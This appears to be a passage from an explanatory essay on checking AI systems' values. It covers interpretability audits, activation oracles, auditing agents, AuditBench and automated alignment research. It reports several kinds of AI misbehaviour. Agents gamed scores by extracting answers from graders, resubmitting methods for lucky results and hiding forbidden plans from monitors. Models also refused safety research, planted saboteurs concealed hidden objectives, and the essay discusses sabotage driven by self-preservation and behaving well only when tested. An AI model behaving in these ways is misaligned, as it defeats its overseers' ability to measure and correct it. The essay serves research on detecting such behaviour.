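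Developers can also test a tool on models with planted flaws before relying on it, even if an AI they distrust wrote the tool. This helps only if the tool's success on the test models is evidence that it will work on the suspect model.

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, sees the field largely as a way to check models before deployment. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long discussions with him, likens this check to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. Developers train a model and use all their tools to find out what it has learned. If it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Ideally they would audit models throughout development, not only just before release.

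At the time, Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI that measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. In arguing for the mulligan, Olah assumed that the model was not trying to deceive the tools. Using the tools during training to reward a model for looking transparent adds the risk that it will learn only to look transparent.

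Olah also thought that people could understand a neural network completely if they were willing to inspect every neuron. The result would be like a readable computer program, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Few people would be willing to inspect that many neurons, which is one reason to give the work to an AI.

### Explaining one neuron at a time

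OpenAI tried this in 2023. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, outline the method. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees some passages of text, with a number showing how strongly the neuron responded to each word, and writes a short explanation, such as "words to do with films".
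2. GPT-4 gets only the explanation and a passage, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real responses. The closer they are, the higher the explanation scores, up to a maximum of 1.

The real responses are recorded, so a made-up explanation should score badly regardless of which model wrote it. If the developer suspected the explainer, they would want an unrelated model to make the predictions.

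The vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons uninteresting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. Better models also wrote better explanations, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method worked less well on neurons from larger models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and some may respond to concepts that people have no word for.

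A high score shows only that the explanation predicts the neuron's responses to text similar to the test text. Other researchers later tested whether neurons responded to everything GPT-4's explanations covered and nothing else, and whether changing a neuron's activity had the effect its explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence of the kind described. This matters for checking values because a value deviation may affect a model's behaviour only in rare situations that the text sample doesn't include.

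Later researchers improved the method while keeping its three steps. They trained models specifically to explain and predict, and they had the explainer write several descriptions and kept the best. They also moved from neurons to features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons and are more likely than individual neurons to represent a single concept. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations down into a few such patterns at a time.

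### Asking one model about another's activations

A developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim would still have to search a very long list of explained features. A faster option is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the example of a model trained to play a word game. It must help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The researchers give this model a prompt and record its activations. They then write a question for the oracle, such as what the secret word is, with a row of placeholder symbols in front. As the oracle processes the placeholders, they add the recorded activations to the oracle's own:

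h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's activity at a placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula scales the recorded activation to the same strength as the oracle's own activity, whichever layer it came from.

The oracle needs training to make sense of this input. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone the model had been told to take. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was favourable. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, so they are almost unlimited. Training took only about 90 hours on a single advanced chip for a model with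 70 billion parameters.

None of the training examples involved a model with a secret, but the oracle still named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used activations. On models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. It equalled or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four such tasks.

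The oracle is often wrong, and because nobody trained it to express uncertainty, it gives an answer even when it has little evidence. A developer who asked whether a model had a hidden aim could get a fluent description of an aim that doesn't exist. The oracle also doesn't show how it reached its answer. Karvonen and colleagues call this approach "black-box interpretability", since the developer is questioning one model that nobody understands about another.

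It is also unclear how much of an oracle's success comes from reading the model's own reasoning. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model is processing, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and answer as any reader would, without using anything the model had inferred from it. This is called text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

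Karvonen and colleagues had tried to rule out text inversion by training models on the tastes of 100 fictional people. They gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, then asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The text doesn't contain the answers, so the oracle could not get them by inverting it. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time with openly available models, up from about 5 per cent without training, and 35 per cent with Claude Haiku 3.5. It can therefore recover some of what a model has learned, though not very reliably. The openly available models, which had no reason to hide anything, answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when the researchers simply asked them.

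*Building Better Activation Oracles* traces some of the weakness to the training data and the word-prediction task. It proposes better practice conversations, text written by the inspected model, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger injection than the formula above gives. These changes solve only part of the problem, and the largest gains would probably come from a better version of the task that can use unlimited text.

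### Agents that run the whole audit

Besides running tools, an auditor has to decide what to look for, try things out, and drop ideas that lead nowhere. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic revived the auditing game to find out whether people could do this for a language model. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

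People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. AI agents can play it repeatedly, starting each time without knowing the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, introduced three such agents.

An investigator agent played the same game as the human teams. It could talk to the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, and the last two proved essential to winning. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

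Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from a model without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and collects anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts that a person then had to read. Anthropic used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4, where it found behaviour that nobody had planted.

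Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent exercise in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They report that a person working with an auditing agent on five models correctly identified the three that would sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. This is reassuring about crude sabotage, but an audit that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The saboteurs also had not been trained in concealment.

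### Why a good tool may not help

AuditBench, the set of 56 models on which Shenoy's team tried its introspection adapter, allows a fairer comparison of tools. To build it, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each in two ways, either with conversations that showed the behaviour or with thousands of invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, in one version by giving them evasive answers to imitate and in the other by also penalising confessions.

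The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any was right. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had | Planted behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, and raw text continued by the model from varied openings | 58.0 |
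| Chat, and user messages invented by the model in varied settings | 53.2 |
| Chat, and answers continued by the model from varied first words | 51.6 |
| Chat, and records of another auditing agent's conversations | 30.9 |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools get the model to produce text in unusual ways, with a helper AI writing a wide range of starting points. None of the three looks inside the model. Tools that used activations did help with one group of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. With the group that was hardest to audit, most tools made the investigator perform worse, and none beat chat alone by more than about 2 percentage points.

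Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often failed to help the investigator even when they had produced good evidence in tests on their own. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of several causes was that the investigator sometimes didn't use the tools it had. Without the helper AI, the raw-text tool did no better than chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs the investigator never used the tool.

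Misleading output did more harm. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. An investigator that read the other agent's records asked the model only about a third as many questions as one with chat alone, and then missed things it would otherwise have found.

The investigator could also fail to understand good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the truth, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Such evidence helped more with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but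 in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

A developer can't test a tool on its own and then trust an audit that uses it. The developer has to test the tool and the auditor together, and repeat the test when either changes. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then, so a more capable auditor would probably make better use of the same tools.

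All 56 models have a planted flaw, and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none. The flaws also come from narrow training, which tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A flaw in a model's values that developed throughout training might be harder to find.

AuditBench also gives a small example of an AI helping to find a fault that nobody had planted. An AI grader read 11,060 records of investigations, looking for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. It found that some models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. This was easy to see in the records, but a person was unlikely to read that many to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the fault to a mistake in the training data, where about 11 per cent of the examples for the affected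 models had a user's message in place of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

### The guarded vault

In these experiments the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. It is harder to train a tool to report information that a model has but people don't. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

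In an example retold by Astral Codex Ten, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, using a mass of sensors and traps that people can't follow. It trains on millions of simulated burglaries. After each one, people check a camera image and reward the AI if it shows the diamond. Eventually the image always does. But the AI would also be rewarded if a thief taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens and stole the real one, and it might even learn to arrange this itself.

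The guard's internal activity presumably contains information about what happened to the diamond, because the guard has to predict the effects of its own actions. So the researchers attach a reporter, an extra output trained to use that activity to answer questions truthfully. One network can support outputs with opposite goals. For example, a chess program that plays against itself can have one output that tries to win for White and another for Black, both using the same knowledge of chess. The reporter therefore doesn't have to share the guard's goal of hiding the theft.

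The difficulty is training it. Training could produce a direct translator, which would report what the guard knows, or a human simulator, which would report what a person watching the camera would believe. As with training for truthfulness in general, correct labels fit both equally well, but if even one photograph fools the labellers, the resulting wrong label favours the simulator.

The staged deceptions and the penalty for complicated models described earlier were both proposals for training this reporter. The penalty could fail, for example, if the guard represented the vault atom by atom. A translator would then have to work out which atoms make up the diamond, and this could be more complicated than simulating a person.

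A third proposal is to replace the guard with one that works on different principles, for instance by describing the vault with a different physical theory, and to penalise any reporter that copes too well. A direct translator should become confused, but a human simulator should not, because it ignores the guard's internal activity. Similarly, if an employer played a Japanese recording to a Chinese interpreter, an honest interpreter would be lost, while one who had been making everything up would carry on as smoothly as before. However, a human simulator could avoid the penalty by giving bad answers whenever the guard looked unfamiliar.

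The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and neither these proposals nor later practical work has produced one. Its standard is much stricter than the one for activation oracles, which can be useful if they are right fairly often. But text inversion is a mild form of the same problem, because an oracle that reconstructs the text and answers as a reader would is doing very nearly what a human simulator does. The experiment with fictional people shows that an oracle can do better when the model knows something that is not in the text, though the researchers could grade its answers because they had made up the people.

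### Who made the tool?

If the suspect model builds the tool, the model's developers have to consider whether it has built in a blind spot. They could instead have a copy, an older model or an unrelated one build it. The choice affects both how well the tool works and how far they can trust it.

In every experiment that Karvonen and colleagues ran, the activation oracle was a retrained copy of the inspected model or of its parent. They note that such tools can also interpret a different model, but cite a finding that models explain their own workings better than other models do. Using the parent is a reasonable compromise if the developer is worried about something that the last round of training introduced. But if the value deviation was already in the parent, the oracle may have inherited it.

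An unrelated model is less likely to have the same flaw or a reason to hide it. AuditBench used an Anthropic model to investigate models built on Meta's Llama, which was possible because talking to a model requires no special access to its internals. People have had longer to study an older model, but it will usually be less capable, and the tool-to-agent gap suggests that a weak auditor can fail to use good evidence. OpenAI's neuron explanations used a newer model to explain an older one, which is the reverse of what bootstrapping requires.

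Ordinary software has a similar problem. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, pointed out that a compromised compiler could insert a backdoor into programs whose source code was clean. It could also insert the same trick into every new version of the compiler, so somebody who read all of the source code would find nothing wrong. Trusting a program therefore requires trusting the tools that built it, as well as the earlier tools that built those.

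David A. Wheeler answered him some twenty years later with a method he called diverse double-compiling. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source code, the final result should match it bit for bit. The independent compiler only has to be free of the same trick, not trustworthy in general. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but people still have to read the source code to make sure that it contains nothing harmful.

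This carries over quite well when the tool is an ordinary program, such as a script that searches activations for a pattern. People can read the program and have an unrelated AI write another from the same description. This carries over badly when the tool is an oracle, which is a trained network that nobody can read. Two oracles trained from different models won't match bit for bit even if both are honest, so the developer can only compare their answers.

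Agreement between two oracles is stronger evidence if they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each misses a certain flaw 40 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 16 per cent of the time. If they always miss it together, because they learned from the same data or derive from the same earlier model, both will miss it 40 per cent of the time and the second oracle adds nothing. A developer could measure how often they fail together on models with planted flaws. But Thompson's compiler would have passed any test on programs other than the ones it was built to corrupt, and a tool from a scheming AI might likewise work on every test model and fail on the AI that made it. Wheeler's condition, that the second tool should come from a source without the same trick, is therefore a better safeguard than further tests of the first.

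### What is a clean result worth?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to reliably confirm that a powerful AI was not deceiving people. He explains why he changed his mind in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had accepted the argument that a clever deceiver can imitate good behaviour perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He agrees that tests of behaviour are unreliable, but argues that interpretability has equally basic problems and that people have held it to a lower standard.

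Current tools miss things, partly because a model can spread one concept over many neurons. Nobody has an independent record of what a model is computing, so researchers can't be sure how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules besides the cleaner structures researchers have found. Above all, showing that something is absent is very difficult. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in 99 per cent of a model doesn't know what the remaining 1 per cent does. A sufficiently capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

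To get round the missing 1 per cent, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. Nanda doubted that people really understand everything in such explanations, but he thought the idea would help if somebody could make it work.

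Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden flaw at 20 per cent, and an audit never flags a sound model. If the audit finds 58 per cent of flaws, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10 per cent. If it finds 22 per cent, the average for the hardest group of models, the chance is still about 16 per cent. A scheming model would presumably be harder to catch than the models in these tests.

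In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious hope, to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking, is probably dead. He made a partial exception for a future in which many very capable AI systems do the research, because he finds it hard to predict what they might discover. Any breakthrough would then come from AI systems whose trustworthiness is in question.

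Nanda still wants more interpretability research, as one layer of protection among several. A tool that misses a lot is still useful if it misses different things from the other checks. Examining activations may still be necessary, even though chat and text continuation succeeded on AuditBench. A reader of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argued that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a commercial model's words may reveal much less than its activations.

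Interpretability can also improve other tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, researchers may be able to alter its activations so that it no longer believes it is being tested. Interpretability can also suggest explanations for strange things a model has already done, and people can then check those explanations by other means. Nanda's team has since concentrated on questions of this sort. For example, if a model puts a security hole into important code, the team wants to find out whether it was scheming or merely confused, which is much easier than proving that a model will never scheme.

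## What happened when models were put to work on alignment research?

Alignment research includes finding faults in a model, repairing them, and checking that the repairs hold. In 2026 several groups gave alignment research to AI agents, mostly versions of Claude. The agents did well when a computer could score each attempt, but badly when they had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress.

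### Learning from a weaker teacher

To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers have a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model has to learn the task despite the errors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

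The agents had to train the strong model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

(result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model trained on correct labels would be right 80 per cent of the time. If the strong model learns from the weak teacher's labels and is right 75 per cent of the time, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the two. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

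That score is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some also extracted correct answers from the scoring system, using tricks the researchers had not predicted. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new data. When they tried two of the ideas on mathematics and programming, the best one worked on both and the other worked only on mathematics.

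Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for it. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents found them on.

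### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, guarded more carefully against this and gave the agents faults that matter more directly for safety. An earlier version, on Anthropic's website, had the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate, because the agents worked only on failures that researchers already know how to measure:

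| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data the model is processing |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model privately knows to be false |
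| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know |

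The agents tried to fix these faults in small, openly available models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would choose a method and describe it in a short paper. One monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code to check that the method did not use test data or copy a stronger model's answers, and another compared the code with the paper. If both monitors approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and reuse each other's code.

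Nobody could change the short paper after the result came in, so an agent couldn't invent a theory afterwards to explain why its method had worked. The paper also let people understand a method without running it.

The agents worked on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

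A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the shares' product. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score was zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, though a small loss could pass.

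For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. The leading method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also helped with almost every failure when tested with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through adversarial scenarios over several turns of conversation. Petri was the cleanest test in the main experiment because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, but had not used the Petri results to choose anything.

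These methods reduced the failures but sometimes fell far short of eliminating them. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they compared the results with two runs of the complete system on sycophancy, which closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The methods were also mostly familiar. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them built on a published technique by retraining the model on better answers it had written itself.

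The choice of benchmarks made a large difference. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues see choosing or building the benchmarks as a job for people, so the agents' success depended partly on human judgement about what to measure.

### Were the agents better than human researchers?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

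The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the failures, however, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing its score, whereas the agents could see how each attempt scored and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The fairest conclusion is that agents can search through far more methods than people can, at about $4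 an hour each to run the model, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

Human ideas didn't help the agents much as starting points either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All of these agents had read the same survey of human research, though, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. But Wen's agents improved faster and reached a higher score when each was given a different broad line of research to start with, because otherwise they soon settled on the same few approaches.

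### Training a stronger successor

In most of these runs, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Bootstrapping requires a weaker model to repair a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version saved partway through training) that had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its finished models. Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability.

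Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures together. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, or made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached a Petri alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

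This is the closest these experiments come to agent N helping to align agent N+1, and the result is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the 65 per cent may partly reflect how well the training data suited that audit. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the company's summary of the work, acknowledges that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Feng's puzzle experiments give some reason to worry, since the honesty of those models changed unpredictably with further training.

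### Cheating, and what else might go wrong

Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 attempts in the main experiment for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none was among the methods that the researchers reported.

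The true number could be higher. Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so any cheating it didn't recognise could have passed every stage. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimised harder for its score might manipulate the evaluation or report only its luckiest runs, which they list as one of three ways automated alignment training could fail.

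Chen and colleagues also worry about faults that have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The agents then have no score to improve. The paper suggests training a model to predict the faults of each new generation from those of earlier ones, and building a system that can turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. The last worry is that a fault that appears only after days of work would take much longer to test than one that shows up in a 30-minute experiment. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

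Missing benchmarks are the most serious of these problems for someone trying to verify an AI's values. A model could improve on all ten tests and still have a hidden objective that none of them measures.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 work that has no such score. They set an agent to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written the papers, and had already spent months on the questions, to review the results as they would a conference submission.

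The agents worked on two questions. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it is suited to. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and more for experiments.

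The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, but the agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Kirgis and his team had asked eleven colleagues for predictions, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

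The agents were much worse at deciding what an experiment had shown. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after tests too small to be conclusive. They finished with more than half of their credit for running the model unspent.

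The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, another copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never accepted one. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but mixed the serious ones with a long list of minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again. The reviewer's performance seems to support the view that checking research is easier than producing it, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning.

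Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent the results, and the agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The failures didn't seem peculiar to one model, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it worked on one of the questions with different software. Two papers are still a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem.

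Chen's and Kirgis's experiments contrast sharply, even though Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher in both. In Chen's set-up, testing a poor idea took half an hour and the score showed that it was poor, so an agent could make 150 attempts without being especially good at choosing between them. Kirgis's agents had no leaderboard that could show whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small, so they had to work this out themselves.

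Wen and colleagues call a problem "outcome-gradable" if a computer can measure success on it. They expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from thinking of ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. They also ask whether agents need good research taste or only a wide variety of ideas, which may be enough when a score can weed out the bad ones. But whether an AI has the values we intended is not outcome-gradable, and designing a score for it would require much of the understanding that people hoped to get from the agents. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They chose measurable failures partly because Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is more dangerous where errors can go unnoticed.

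### Claude evaluating Claude

AI developers already use models to help evaluate other models, and sometimes a model helps evaluate itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, includes an extensive alignment assessment. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it.

According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay about the card, Anthropic wrote that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", but that the company had found no evidence of anything dangerous. The essay argues that this acknowledges the problem without solving it. The criticism is fair, because some of the evidence about Opus 4.6 came from software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. Anthropic could have had people or an unrelated model check those repairs,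 but it evidently felt it lacked the time.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most of it is "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision. He connects this with the pace of releases. By then Anthropic was releasing models every month or two, and outside testers had only days with each. Mowshowitz also quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who listed the amount of evaluation done by Opus 4.6 and related models among his main concerns.

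A model's review of a related model's assessment need not be flattering. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 and published its comments. They noted that the assessment was done under real time pressure and acknowledged that some questions remained unexplained. The comments were candid but added little to what the assessment had already conceded.

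*Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic also tested whether Claude models rated a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable preference, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This is good evidence that those two models don't favour a transcript just because it is labelled as Claude's, but it doesn't rule out that they miss the same flaws as the model that wrote it.

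In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training a smaller model and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Helping to train a model is different from helping to evaluate it, but outsiders need to know about both to judge whether a flaw could have passed from one model to another.

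### Would a model spoil safety research?

The harm would be much greater if a model used its position in the laboratory to undermine safety work on purpose. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists eight ways Anthropic thinks sabotage by a model could help bring about a later catastrophe. Two involve safety research, which a model could damage by doing slightly poor work throughout or by spoiling particular projects.

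Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether current models do this when they have the chance. In their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the model plays a research assistant inside a frontier AI company. Some of its tasks involve research on the model itself that could lead to its replacement, and others involve research on a different model. The researchers also varied whether the research had a safety purpose or a more general one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

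These variations help to separate possible motives. If a model did bad work only when the research threatened to replace it, self-preservation would be a likely motive. If it did equally bad work on general research under the same threat, hostility to safety research would be a less likely motive. AI graders judged the work against descriptions of good work, poor work and sabotage for each scenario.

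Souly and colleagues tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. Unlike sabotage, an open refusal is visible to the developer, who can find another way to do the work. Refusals are still a problem for any plan that depends on these models to do safety research, even if they are well meant.

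Finding no sabotage in a test doesn't rule out rare cases. Even if a model behaved well in 1,000 independent tests, it could still sabotage about 3 tasks in 1,000, and a laboratory might give it many thousands of tasks. Subtle sabotage could also escape notice. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest work. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement. The best models scored somewhat higher, at about 0.74.

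A model may also realise that it is being tested. A scheming model would then have a strong reason to do careful, honest work until it believed that the research was real. Even a model that was not scheming might behave better if it thought it was being tested.

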